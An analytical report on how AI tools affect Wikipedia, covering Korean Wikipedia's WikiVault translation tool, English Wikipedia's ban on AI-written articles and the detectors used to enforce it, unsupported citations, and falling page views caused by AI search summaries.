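Communities can also restrict translation tools. English Wikipedia allows only experienced editors to publish articles through Content Translation. The software can block a draft if the editor has changed too little of the machine translation, but it can't check whether the changes were correct. Neither restriction stops someone from pasting in a translation from another website.

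Such limits matter more as translation tools add smaller languages, as Google Translate has since done with Greenlandic. Larger communities can build their own tools, as Korean editors did with WikiVault, the subject of *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026).

Developers can avoid some of the damage by choosing their sources with help from people who speak the language. Katz and colleagues needed only one processor and about 207 hours to train their Yiddish model. Finding enough good text was harder, and they could do it only because the Yiddish Book Center had already digitised its library.

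## Korean Wikipedia's translation tool, WikiVault

Korean Wikipedia has a community of fluent editors, which the Greenlandic edition never had, and they can correct machine translations. In spring 2025 it introduced WikiVault, an editing tool that uses a large language model mainly to translate articles from English. A few dozen people then added more than a quarter of the edition's new text, and translations arrived faster than the community could check them.

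Inhwa Song of Princeton University and three colleagues examined the tool's first ten months in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (October 2026). They analysed public records of edits and page views, and interviewed ten of the 55 editors who had used the tool, but none who had avoided it. One interviewee became a co-author after the interview but did not analyse their own answers. Ted Yoo, one of the four authors, developed WikiVault, according to Wikipedia's WikiVault page. Outsiders can't check the interviews the way they can check the edit counts.

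### Too few people to translate

One editor told the researchers that Korean Wikipedia had roughly 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. Counts from December 2026 are similar. The Korean edition has 776,000 articles, 10.7% of the English total, and 5,110 accounts with at least one edit in the past 30 days, 2.0% of the English total. That is about 152 articles per account, compared with 29 on English Wikipedia.

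The same editor said that long-time contributors had less time to edit as they reached their thirties and forties. Korean-language sources are also scarce on many subjects, so translation from English is one of the main ways to cover them. Wikipedia's own Content Translation tool did not help much, because it handled elements that differ between editions badly and produced poor Korean. One editor preferred to translate from scratch. Part of the difficulty is that Korean grammar marks politeness, and general translation software tends to mix politeness levels, while an encyclopedia needs one plain style throughout.

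### From an English article to a Korean one

To translate an article about a London musical, an editor finds the English version in WikiVault and selects all or part of it. The software tidies the wikitext and looks for a Korean counterpart to each link, so a link to the English article on London becomes a link to the Korean one. If Korean Wikipedia has no article on a linked subject, the translation has a red link, and some editors feel an urge to translate that article too.

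Templates such as infoboxes are harder to translate, because the same template can work differently in the two editions. WikiVault translates only a template's name and the values editors have entered in it. The developer chose to keep some templates that have no Korean version, since the community might want to create them. The software also removes references before translation and restores them afterwards, which editors used to do by hand.

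A language model then translates the prose. In June 2025 the model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to *WikiProject Korea/WikiVault*, an English summary of the tool's documentation by the Wikipedia editor grapesurgeon. After a final clean-up of the links, the editor using the tool sees the English and Korean side by side, makes corrections, and publishes the article or saves it as a draft. The tool can translate only from English Wikipedia.

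WikiVault can also search Google for sources and draft an article from them, but people rarely use this function. From July 2025 onwards, 99.3% of the articles people created with WikiVault were translations. One editor tried the search function on *gochujang-jjigae*, a Korean stew, and got a useful outline, but it was based on blogs and columns that Wikipedia would not accept as sources.

Each edit made with the tool gets a "wikivault" tag in the article's history. Wikimedia Korea, the local association that funded the project, asked for the tag so that people could track the edits. Researchers studying other AI-written text on Wikipedia usually have no such label and must guess which articles contain it.

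Registered users must switch WikiVault on in their preferences. One editor said this requirement was intentional, because people might otherwise create many articles quickly and leave others to clean them up. The requirement also made editors who did not follow community discussions less likely to learn about the tool.

The people behind WikiVault launched it without a community-wide debate. One of them explained that announcing an AI tool before anyone could try it would have led to a long and exhausting argument about AI. Korean Wikipedia did not require approval for such add-ons, and they could withdraw the tool if the response was bad. When administrators introduced it in May 2025, almost everyone who replied was also an administrator, and most simply thanked the developer, according to grapesurgeon. People argued about it later, after they had seen how much text it could produce.

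### A quarter of the new text from 55 people

Song and colleagues counted contributions to articles from 1 May 2025 to 23 February 2026, leaving out bots.

| | All of Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | WikiVault's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors with 1 or more edits in the period | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Added text, in megabytes | 814 | 220 | 27.0% |

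The 55 users created an average of 138 articles each with the tool. A WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes, compared with roughly 400 for other edits. Nearly 80% of the users had already made more than 1,000 edits before they tried it, so the tool mostly increased the output of experienced editors. Most of the 49,080 people in the first row probably edited only a few times, so the 55 users probably make up more than 0.11% of regular contributors.

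The 27% is measured in wikitext, which includes links, templates and citations. Translations from English tend to include many citations. Dataset builders strip out much of this material, so WikiVault's share of the new prose could be lower.

The study also reports that pages edited with WikiVault received 36.6% of all page views. That figure is doubtful because it rests on a total of 8.8 million views, or about 11 per article in almost ten months. This total looks too low for the whole edition, and the paper does not explain it. Even if the figure is correct, it includes views that existing articles would have received anyway.

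### Comparing articles with and without the tool

The researchers made two comparisons to find out what happened to articles after someone used WikiVault on them. The first took 1,767 existing articles and paired each with one that nobody had edited with the tool. The two articles in a pair dated from the same month and either both had an English counterpart at that time or both lacked one. They were also similar in subject, length, page views and recent editing. The researchers followed each pair for four weeks before and four weeks after the WikiVault edit, using a form of difference-in-differences:

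log E(Y) = αT + Σ βₖTDₖ + γ

Here E(Y) is the expected length or number of views in a given week. T is 1 for an article edited with WikiVault and 0 for its match, Dₖ is 1 in week k, and γ accounts for anything that affected all articles in that calendar week. The sum leaves out the week just before the edit, so each βₖ measures how much the gap between the two groups had changed since that week. Raising e to the power βₖ expresses this change as a ratio. If the two groups started at the same average length, a ratio of 2 means that the edited articles had become twice as long as their matches on average.

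Articles created with WikiVault have no earlier history to compare, so for the second comparison the team paired 4,360 of them with other new articles from the same week that covered the same broad topic and also had an English counterpart. They followed both groups for twelve weeks. In the table, week 0 is the week of the WikiVault edit or of the article's creation.

| WikiVault articles compared with their matches | Existing articles | New articles |
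|---|---|---|
| Length, week 0 | 9.1 times | 1.68 times |
| Length, last week measured | 2.6 times | 1.65 times |
| Page views, week 0 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Page views, last week measured | 2.0 times | 0.5 times |
| Chance of an edit, week 1 | +8.2 points | −1.9 points |
| Chance of losing some text, week 1 | +5.4 points | +2.0 points |

The clearest result is for the length of new articles. WikiVault articles started out 68% longer than their matches and were still 65% longer after twelve weeks, so editors did not go on to delete much of the imported text. They did trim some of it early, as WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely than their matches to lose some text in the week they were created.

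Existing articles also became much longer, but it is unclear how much of the increase lasted. The ratio fell from 9.1 to 4.4 in a single week, as if about half the text had disappeared. Yet only about 5% more of the edited articles than of their matches lost any text that week. Those few articles would have needed to contain around half of all the text to explain the drop, so the study's length measurements may be wrong.

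Page views are even harder to interpret. Existing articles had twice as many views as their matches by the fourth week, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.06 to 3.77 times. New articles had more views than their matches for only two weeks, and about half as many in weeks 11 and 12. The paper's abstract describes the tool's articles as "more widely viewed", which is not true of new articles over the full twelve weeks.

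Matching can't account for why an editor chose an article at a particular time. If an actor dies and an editor expands the actor's page that day, views will rise whether or not the new text comes from WikiVault. A test for differences between the two groups' views before the edit fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), so it offers only limited reassurance that the groups were comparable.

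The choice of matches also limits the first comparison. In a typical week, about 99% of the matched existing articles received no edit. The study therefore compares a large WikiVault edit with no edit, and a large translation by hand might have had similar effects. A fairer test of the tool would compare WikiVault edits with other translations of similar length.

The researchers did not match new articles by who wrote them. A veteran's translation about a musical could be paired with a beginner's few lines about a pop song, since both are about culture. Some of the difference in length probably comes from the writers' experience, and some from translating English articles that were already long.

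Neither comparison measures accuracy. Wikipedia's WikiVault page lists the project's original questions, including whether other editors revert WikiVault edits more often and whether newcomers who start with the tool keep editing. The paper does not answer either question. The researchers had planned to study newcomers but found that few used the tool.

### Translations waiting for review

Before WikiVault, translators spent much of their time writing Korean sentences and repairing wikitext. With the tool, most of the remaining work is checking the output, and the interviewees varied widely in how thoroughly they did this. One compared WikiVault's version with both the English original and Google Translate. Another usually published the output immediately and planned to review it later. A third saw little need for a thorough review because they found the translations so similar to their own.

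Korean Wikipedia already had a category for unreviewed translations, and volunteers had held events to repair them when there were few enough to manage. WikiVault users created an average of about 25 articles a day, many of them long, so reviewers would have had to check that many daily to stop the backlog growing. One administrator told the researchers that 3,366 articles were still awaiting review. That equals 44% of the articles created with WikiVault, although the category may also include other translations.

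Editors responded by creating a separate category for unreviewed WikiVault translations and forming a team to work through it. When the backlog persisted, one editor began to fear that someone would propose banning AI altogether. (English Wikipedia later limited AI-generated text to narrow exceptions.) The editor instead suggested limiting how many translations each person could make per day and letting administrators restrict anyone who abused the tool. After a public discussion, a daily limit per user took effect on 23 February 2026. The study's data end on the same day, so they can't show whether the limit reduced the backlog.

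The evidence for a shift from writing to reviewing comes mainly from the interviews, since the study did not record how long people spent on either. Its counts of later edits are an imperfect substitute because they include translators' corrections to their own work and miss reviews that led to no changes. New WikiVault articles were slightly less likely than others to be edited in the week after creation. They may have needed fewer corrections, or fewer people may have checked them.

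The Open Knowledge Association, which pays translators by the hour, gives a better idea of the time involved. It has published about 10,000 articles across several Wikipedias. In *Ten thousand translated articles*, 7804j describes the same change from inside the association, where newer language models produced clearer drafts, so translators spent less time rewriting and more time checking claims and citations. An evaluation of 119 of the association's articles covered 1,068 hours of work, about nine hours per article. At that rate, WikiVault's 7,607 new articles would have taken 68,000 hours, or more than four hours a day from each of the 55 users. They probably spent far less, though the association's articles may have been longer or more difficult.

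Checking the translation alone would not catch every error. In the association's most serious case, a translator added material that was not in the original article, with a citation to a page on an unrelated subject. 7804j reports that people flagged well under 1% of the articles for problems of this kind, but the true error rate could be higher because that figure includes only problems someone noticed.

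The tool also changed what editors enjoyed about the work. One liked translating by hand because it meant thinking harder about the context, but used WikiVault when tired and was happy just to check the result. Another, a newcomer, said that without it he might have given up while trying to learn Wikipedia's technical conventions. Song and colleagues worry about the longer term, because reviewing depends on skills that experienced editors gained through the kind of work the tool now does. If newcomers no longer do that work, the edition may have trouble replacing its reviewers.

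### English choices in Korean articles

A translated article keeps the original's decisions about what to include, what to emphasise and which sources to trust. Some of these decisions conflict with Korean Wikipedia's standards. One administrator said that calling an athlete one of the world's best can be acceptable on English Wikipedia but violates the Korean edition's interpretation of neutrality, even with a source. The same administrator changed Central Asian names that the English articles had taken from Russian, using forms closer to Uzbek and other local languages. Another editor added background that English articles assume their readers know.

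Sources are harder to adapt. Interviewees generally trusted the references in English articles, partly because they had little choice. One checked sources that were free online but often could not get those that required a library. A Korean article can therefore cite a book that nobody involved in the translation has read. In that case, the claim still depends on the English Wikipedia editor's use of the book, and nobody has checked it a second time.

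One administrator also saw more editors treating English Wikipedia's infoboxes and article style as the correct ones. Interviewees suggested that editors increasingly treated English Wikipedia's editorial choices and conventions as standards. These are impressions, and the study did not measure whether Korean articles had become more similar to English ones. The impressions fit the tool's design, which makes English articles much easier to import than articles in other languages. An editor who also translates from Japanese still had to work through those articles largely line by line.

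Some editors responded by working more on subjects that WikiVault could not help with. One travelled to Gongju and Buyeo, two historic Korean cities, to take photographs and collect local material. After people warned that the edition might become a mirror of English Wikipedia, the community held an event to write about Korean subjects. Expectations for featured articles also seemed to change. One editor said reviewers increasingly wanted something that a translation alone would not provide, such as information from Korean-language sources.

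So far the tool does not seem to have displaced such work. The amount of text editors added each week to articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly stable after WikiVault arrived. But few people used the tool, so the result could change if it became popular.

### More Korean text for training, but less of it independent

Song and colleagues did not train a model, so any effect on language models is an inference. WikiVault's translations will probably enter most Korean Wikipedia datasets, whether reviewed or not. If the tool displaced no other work, it increased the amount of new text by 37%. A model trained on that text may give better answers in Korean about subjects the edition previously lacked, since models recall facts better when more documents contain them. The effect on the whole edition is probably small for now, because the 7,607 new articles are about 1% of the total.

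The extra text adds less information than the same amount of original writing would, at least for a model that also trains on English Wikipedia. Suppose the English article on a theatre gives the wrong opening year. The translation repeats the year in Korean, with the same citation, and the model trains on the error in two languages. A user who asks for the opening year in both languages may take the matching answers as confirmation. If an editor later corrects the English article, the Korean one stays wrong until someone updates it.

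The new text is also more dependent on language models, because Gemini drafted most of the sentences. Human corrections reduce that dependence, but thousands of articles may have had few or none. Developers could use WikiVault's tags to exclude these articles, or to train one model with them and another without. However, the tags are in the edit history, so datasets that contain only the current text of articles omit them.

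## AI-written articles on English Wikipedia and the rule against them

In March 2026 the editors of English Wikipedia adopted a rule against using large language models to write or rewrite articles. By then, volunteers had been finding chatbot-written articles for more than two years. Many of these articles cited real sources that did not support the text. Korean Wikipedia took a different course with WikiVault and lets people publish a model's translations up to a daily limit.

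### How volunteers recognise chatbot text

In December 2023, a few editors on Wikipedia's Discord server noticed similar wording in some odd articles. The articles described buildings as standing "as a testament" to something and towns as having a "rich cultural heritage", and they ended with a conclusion, which encyclopedia articles don't have. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, the editors got similar prose from ChatGPT. They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that looks for such text and repairs or removes it.

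The stock phrases became less useful for spotting AI-written articles as models changed. By 2025 the volunteers were looking at the structure of the prose, such as constant use of groups of three, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026). No single such habit proves that an article is AI-written, but several together justify a closer look, as does an account that posts five articles of several thousand words in five minutes.

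Citations can provide stronger evidence. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once had AI-written passages that cited real German and French works unrelated to the subject. The French work was about a different organism (林, 2026, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*). The group's guide advises anyone who finds such a passage to check the same person's other recent additions.

### From fast deletion to a general ban

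Editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for about a week, while a chatbot can produce another article in seconds. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one editor argued that bogus text must be as quick to delete as it is to generate. In August 2025 the community allowed administrators to delete some AI-written pages without a discussion.

The fast-deletion rule requires clear signs of machine writing, such as a chatbot's reply to the user left in the page or citations to works that don't exist. 林 explains that administrators must first rule out innocent causes such as typing errors and dead links, and that one bad citation is not enough. A high score from an AI detector is not valid grounds either. The rule therefore works best against people who did not read what they pasted. The page's creator can object on the talk page and ask for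 a review after deletion. Ellia Lebleu, one of the cleanup group's founders, called the rule a "band-aid" at the time.

A broader guideline against using language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" followed on 24 November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not mention using a model to rewrite an existing article or add a section to one.

The March 2026 rule covers both. Forty-four editors supported it and two opposed it. These 46 editors were about one in 800 of the accounts that make five or more edits a month, so the count does not show what most editors think.

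Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to "generate or rewrite article content", because the results often violate the site's core policies. It has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance.

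Two copies of the guideline differ on how much a model may change under the first exception. The one in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allows "basic copyedits", while the other allows "refinements", which could include more. Both warn that a model asked for small corrections may change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it.

Translation carries a similar risk. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that the Open Knowledge Association told its paid translators to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT and keep suggestions that made it more readable without changing the meaning. That goes beyond translation, and an editor who did it to someone else's text today would probably break the rule.

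### Two estimates of scale

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff checked about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 with two AI-text detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars. They set the detectors to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. At that setting, the detectors flagged about 5% of the August 2024 articles.

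The share that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. If p is the true share, s is the proportion of AI-written articles that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of human-written ones that it flags by mistake, then:

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a detector flagged 5% of all articles, including 1% of the human-written ones, the true share of AI-written articles would be about 4% if it caught all of them and about 8% if it caught half. Brooks and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, which is correct only if the detectors missed more AI-written articles than they wrongly flagged human-written ones.

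The later figures are three to four times as high. Lebleu worked with Pangram, which makes another detector, and gave the results in an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on 21 October 2026. Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts at the end of 2025, and 15% to 16% in early 2026. These numbers come from a French summary of the interview on the site Le Fil IA. AI agents wrote the summary and no human read it before publication, so the numbers may be inaccurate.

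Part of the gap between 5% and 20% is probably real growth, since more than a year separates the samples. The later sample also includes drafts submitted for review, which may never become articles, so it reflects what people try to add more than what readers find. Pangram may also catch text that the two earlier detectors would have missed. Huang and colleagues' much lower estimate, about 1%, is for existing articles, most of which predate ChatGPT.

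### Detector errors and the fall in early 2026

In tests on text from before ChatGPT, Pangram labelled none of it as AI-written, which is why Lebleu could treat its figures as a very cautious minimum. Researchers working with Wiki Education, an organisation that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, ran a similar test on student edits made between 2015 and ChatGPT's release. Pangram was not given the dates, and it classed all the edits as human.

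That is strong evidence about older text but weaker evidence about what people write now, because many use software to polish their prose. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* found that small corrections by the writing tool Grammarly never set off the detector, but that its more advanced features did. Pangram also wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines, which have more lists and fragments than full sentences. In a handful of other cases, Pangram correctly flagged a passage as AI-written, but the student had copied it from an existing article to work on, not generated it.

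Tests on old text also cannot measure how much AI writing a detector misses, so the fall from 20% to about 15% is hard to interpret. With no false positives, the flagged share equals the share of new pages written by AI multiplied by the fraction of those pages that the detector catches. If AI wrote a quarter of new pages throughout, Pangram would flag 20% of new pages if it caught four in five of the AI-written ones, and 15% if it caught three in five. New models could have caused such a drop by writing in ways that Pangram was not yet trained to recognise, and Lebleu considers this as plausible as an effect of the rules.

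The March rule may not explain the fall, since "early 2026" may mean January and February, before the rule took effect. The November guideline and fast deletion were already in force and may have discouraged some people from submitting AI-written articles. They also gave people a reason to reword a chatbot's output, which would lower the flagged share without reducing the amount of AI text. Chatbot refusals may also have contributed, since Claude sometimes refuses to write a Wikipedia article and refers the user to the site's rules.

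A difference-in-differences comparison with an edition that has no such rules could help, because new models would make detection harder in both. It would work only if the detector lost accuracy at the same rate in both languages.

### Real sources that do not support the text

The number of AI-written articles matters less if their content is sound. Wiki Education was well placed to check this because its programmes supply about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors and it can trace their work. In 2025 it used Pangram to scan all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022, and Pangram flagged 178, or about 6%. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

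Wiki Education expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they attributed plausible statements to real, relevant sources that did not contain them. Wiki Education reports that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

A statement may be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, but readers can't verify it from that citation. They can discover the mismatch by opening the source, whereas a model trained on articles without their reference lists learns the statement without its source.

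The check had no comparison group, because Wiki Education does not report how often articles that Pangram classified as human-written failed the same test. People also cite sources that don't support their claims, though an author who had read the sources is unlikely to get nearly every sentence wrong. A more serious limit is that detectors tend to catch AI text that people have barely changed. The findings therefore apply mainly to unedited chatbot output from newcomers, and much less to text that an experienced editor has reworked.

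In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began scanning its participants' edits almost as they made them. It sent automatic emails to people whose text Pangram flagged, and taught everyone not to paste from a chatbot. Only 5% of the autumn's 6,357 new editors had flagged text in live articles, compared with the 25% staff had expected from the earlier trend. The effect may be smaller than this gap suggests, because 25% was a forecast and some students may have learned to disguise the text. But some students clearly understood the explanations, because they removed their own additions after getting the email.

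### Minutes to write and hours to check

Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract, under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's article breaks this contract, even with good intentions. Wiki Education's staff concluded that verifying AI-written articles took far longer than it would have taken staff to research and write the articles.

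This example uses invented times. An article has 40 cited sentences, and an editor takes three minutes to check each one by opening the source and finding the relevant passage.

| | Minutes to write | Minutes to check | Minutes of checking per minute of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who reads the sources | 300 | 120 | 0.4 |
| A chatbot | 5 | 120 | 24 |
| A chatbot, with its reply left in the text | 5 | 5 | 1 |

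In an hour, one person with a chatbot could produce 12 such articles, which would take reviewers 24 hours to check. English Wikipedia has recently gained about 550 articles a day. If one in twenty were like those in the second row, checking that share would take about 55 hours a day.

The last row shows why fast deletion helps, and how easily people can avoid it. An author can move an article up to the second row in a few seconds by removing the chatbot's reply before posting. The March rule goes further, because reviewers can now object to text because a model wrote it, without first showing that it is wrong. They still have to establish that a model wrote it. The guideline says that some people write like chatbots, and it requires more than stylistic evidence to punish anyone.

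Easily generated text also helps people who want to mislead. In *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Wiki Education's account of a September panel discussion, the organisation's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, explains that promoting a product in Wikipedia's neutral tone used to take real effort. Editors also judged how far to trust a stranger partly by how well the person wrote, but fluent AI text makes writing quality a poor guide. Chatbots quickly retrieve new Wikipedia edits, so even obscure articles have become worth manipulating.

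### Easier to start, harder to succeed

AI also changes how people learn to edit. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their work, 11 on recorded calls and five by email.

Language models made it easier for newcomers to begin. Without one, one newcomer would have had to pay for transport to a library to find out whether a subject was worth pursuing. Another, whose first language was not English, had ChatGPT proofread his writing. But a newcomer who uses a model to draft an article must judge whether the result is neutral, whether the sources are good enough and what to cut. One said he had read a model's text several times and still could not tell whether it was any good. He understood the problem only after another editor pointed it out.

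Experienced editors already had that judgement. One, who had been editing for 20 years, was researching fruit and vegetables when ChatGPT suggested a section on a hybrid he had not heard of. He checked that the information was correct and added it. Several said their work had improved and other editors received it well, while newcomers described warnings and rejections.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models make it easier to start contributing to Wikipedia but raise the demands on newcomers. Newcomers traditionally began with small jobs such as fixing grammar, and learned the rules from other people's reactions. Someone who starts with a complete AI-drafted article skips that stage and faces the hardest decisions first.

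The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only four of the 16 editors reported making around 200 edits or fewer, and much of the testimony about newcomers came from veterans. The experienced editors also judged for themselves whether the models had improved their work. The two groups used the models for different tasks, with veterans often asking for ideas, code or copyediting, and this may explain some of the difference in results. If the account is right, AI could attract beginners and still make recruitment worse, because newcomers are less likely to stay when other editors reject their work.

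### AI help without AI text

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, opposes letting AI edit articles directly. In June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that newer models make up less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He thought AI could usefully alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Wales was talking about software that makes edits itself, but the March rule also covers a person who has a model draft a paragraph and then checks every word.

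The Wikimedia Foundation's strategy likewise puts AI in a supporting role. Zhou and colleagues describe it as continued investment in tools that support editing and improve editors' experience. One recent tool, Paste Check, became standard on English Wikipedia on 24 September 2026 and on the other editions two weeks later. When someone pastes a long enough passage into the visual editor, the tool looks for hidden information showing that the text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. If it finds any, it prompts the person to remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. It can't recognise AI text that no longer carries this information, and it doesn't check whether the sources support the text.

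The rule also allows the use of AI for research, according to Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models. Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous form whenever they used AI for their Wikipedia work. In 87% of the 102 responses, students said AI was helpful, for example for finding sources or spotting gaps in an article. No student reported using it to draft text.

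AI could make checking faster, too. A member of the cleanup group built a tool that compares the claims on a page with the cited sources, and Wiki Education's *Announcing the 2026–2027 Annual Plan* includes work on tools for the same purpose. The existing tool relies on a language model and makes mistakes, so a person has to confirm what it finds. In the example above, a tool that reduced checking from 120 minutes to 20 would still leave four minutes of checking for every minute of writing.

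Some editors think the ban goes too far. In 2023 the community had thought a ban would be too harsh because AI could save so much time. An editor with 16 years' experience, writing in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, calls the English and German policies extreme. The editor says they were falsely accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly their own work, and that their complaints to two bodies had no result. This is one person's side of a dispute, but a veteran editor in Zhou and colleagues' study also described a false accusation, and another had seen people attack a good article merely because it was written with the help of AI.

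The best argument against the ban is that it prohibits good text along with bad. In 2025, Wiki Education used a narrower test, letting flagged text return if the instructor could confirm the facts and find them in the cited sources. Many instructors tried and could not. The test worked because each student had an expert willing to check the text. An anonymous contributor has no such expert, and reviewers can't see whether the contributor checked anything. The ban is therefore easier to defend as a way to save reviewers' time than as a judgement that AI-written text is always bad.

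### Whether the evidence still applies

Wiki Education's check covered articles written by mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Its staff warned that the findings might not hold throughout 2026. Invented references have become rarer, largely because chatbots now retrieve real sources.

At the panel in September 2026, Ross said current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said he could always find something in his students' flagged text that failed verification. He added that chatbots tend to use free web pages over authoritative books and paywalled research, a weakness that could persist even if every citation were correct.

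Both speakers are experienced observers, but neither gave error rates. Finding one fault in each article is much weaker evidence of poor quality than finding faults in nearly every sentence, and many human-written articles would also have at least one. Both speakers work with text that Pangram has flagged, so their samples exclude AI-written text good enough to escape detection. Students also may not be using the strongest models.

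Better models could even make the remaining errors slower to find. If 36 of the 40 cited sentences in the earlier example are unsupported, a reviewer who checks two at random, which takes six minutes, has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only four are unsupported, the reviewer must check 21 sentences for a 95% chance of finding one, which takes more than an hour. The article with four unsupported sentences is far better, but its errors are more likely to go unnoticed and enter the next dump.

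Researchers could test whether the ban is still justified on grounds of quality by having current models and experienced editors write about the same subjects with the same access to sources. Reviewers would then check every citation without knowing who or what wrote each article. If the models did as well as the editors, the remaining arguments for the ban would be the volume of text models can produce, what newcomers fail to learn when models write for them, and the value of an encyclopedia written by people.

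## AI summaries and the flow of readers who become editors

According to Henner, Wikipedia has always recruited most successfully from its own readers, who notice an error or a gap in an article, click "edit" and become contributors. AI summaries could interrupt this. If Google or a chatbot answers a question using an article's content, the person asking has less reason to visit the article. The fear is that fewer visits will mean fewer new editors and donors, and that articles will then get worse because too few people maintain them. There is good evidence that AI summaries reduce visits, much weaker evidence that this reduces editing, and almost none about the effect on article quality.

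### How far readership has fallen

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that people had viewed about 8% fewer Wikipedia pages over the previous few months than in the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines that summarise Wikipedia's articles and chatbots trained on them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

The Foundation found the decline only after improving its bot filter. *Wikipedia says traffic is falling due to AI search summaries* (Ha, 2025) explains that traffic had seemed unusually high in May and June 2025, but much of it came from bots built to evade detection. Small filtering errors matter because there are so many bots. The Pew Research Center puts human views at about 508 million a day over the past decade, or 185 billion a year, and non-human views at more than 88 billion in 2025. If the filter mistook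 one bot view in ten for a human one, the human total would be almost 5% too high. The 8% figure is therefore reliable only if the Foundation removed bots equally well from the 2024 count, since any extra bots left in that count would make the fall look larger.

Comparisons over longer periods give different figures. Henner reports page views for all Wikimedia projects and the analytics company Similarweb's estimate of visits to Wikipedia. *Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) sampled 5,000 of the articles that editors consider most important and followed them in eight languages. Villa's earlier post, *Career articles on Wikipedia* (2026), covered articles about occupations.

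| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Human page views, Wikipedia | Several months of 2025, compared with 2024 | −8% |
| Page views, all Wikimedia projects | 2016 to 2025 | −9% |
| Visits to Wikipedia (Similarweb) | 2022 to 2025 | −23% |
| Page views, important articles in eight languages | 2016–19 to the year ending March 2026 | −26% |
| Page views, 106 popular career articles | Year ending March 2026, compared with the year before | −21% |

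Much of the decline appears to be recent. Henner's total for 2025 is 177 billion views. If that was 8% below 2024, the 2024 total was about 192 billion, almost the same as the 194 billion he gives for 2016. The career articles show a similar pattern, drifting until 2024 and then falling sharply.

### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI summaries (AI Overviews) above the ordinary links for searchers in the United States. It did not show them by default in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay for a difference-in-differences study. They compared the English Wikipedia versions of about 500,000 articles with the German versions, and the English versions of about 531,000 articles with the French versions.

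The Foundation publishes monthly counts of how often people reach each article from a search engine. These counts don't show readers' countries, so the researchers used language as a substitute for country. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe.

| Average monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
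|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English visits fell to 84.3% of their earlier level and German visits to 89.2%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 94.5%, so English articles lost about 5.5% of their search visits relative to German ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated the effect with this model:

E(R) = exp(α + δ + β × English × Post)

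Here R is the number of search visits to one language version of an article in one month. α represents that version's usual popularity, and δ represents anything that affected both languages in that month. English × Post is 1 for English articles from May 2024 onwards and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was −0.0561, which means search visits fell by 5.45% (e^−0.0561 = 0.9455). The comparison with French gave a fall of 4.82%.

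German visits also fell by more than a tenth without AI Overviews, so most of the drop in English visits had other causes. The season is probably one of them, as the earlier period covers winter and early spring and the later one includes the summer.

The researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. By Pew's count, the edition receives roughly 7.6 billion views a month, about half of all Wikipedia views, so the loss is about 1.3% of the edition's views. The true figure is higher, because the study left out many articles and could not count the other pages those visitors would have opened. Even so, the feature's American launch probably explains only a small part of the 8% fall in 2025. The effect may have grown as Google extended the feature to more countries.

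The effect on people who could see AI Overviews must have been larger than 5%. If American readers accounted for the entire loss, they made about 12% to 14% fewer search visits.

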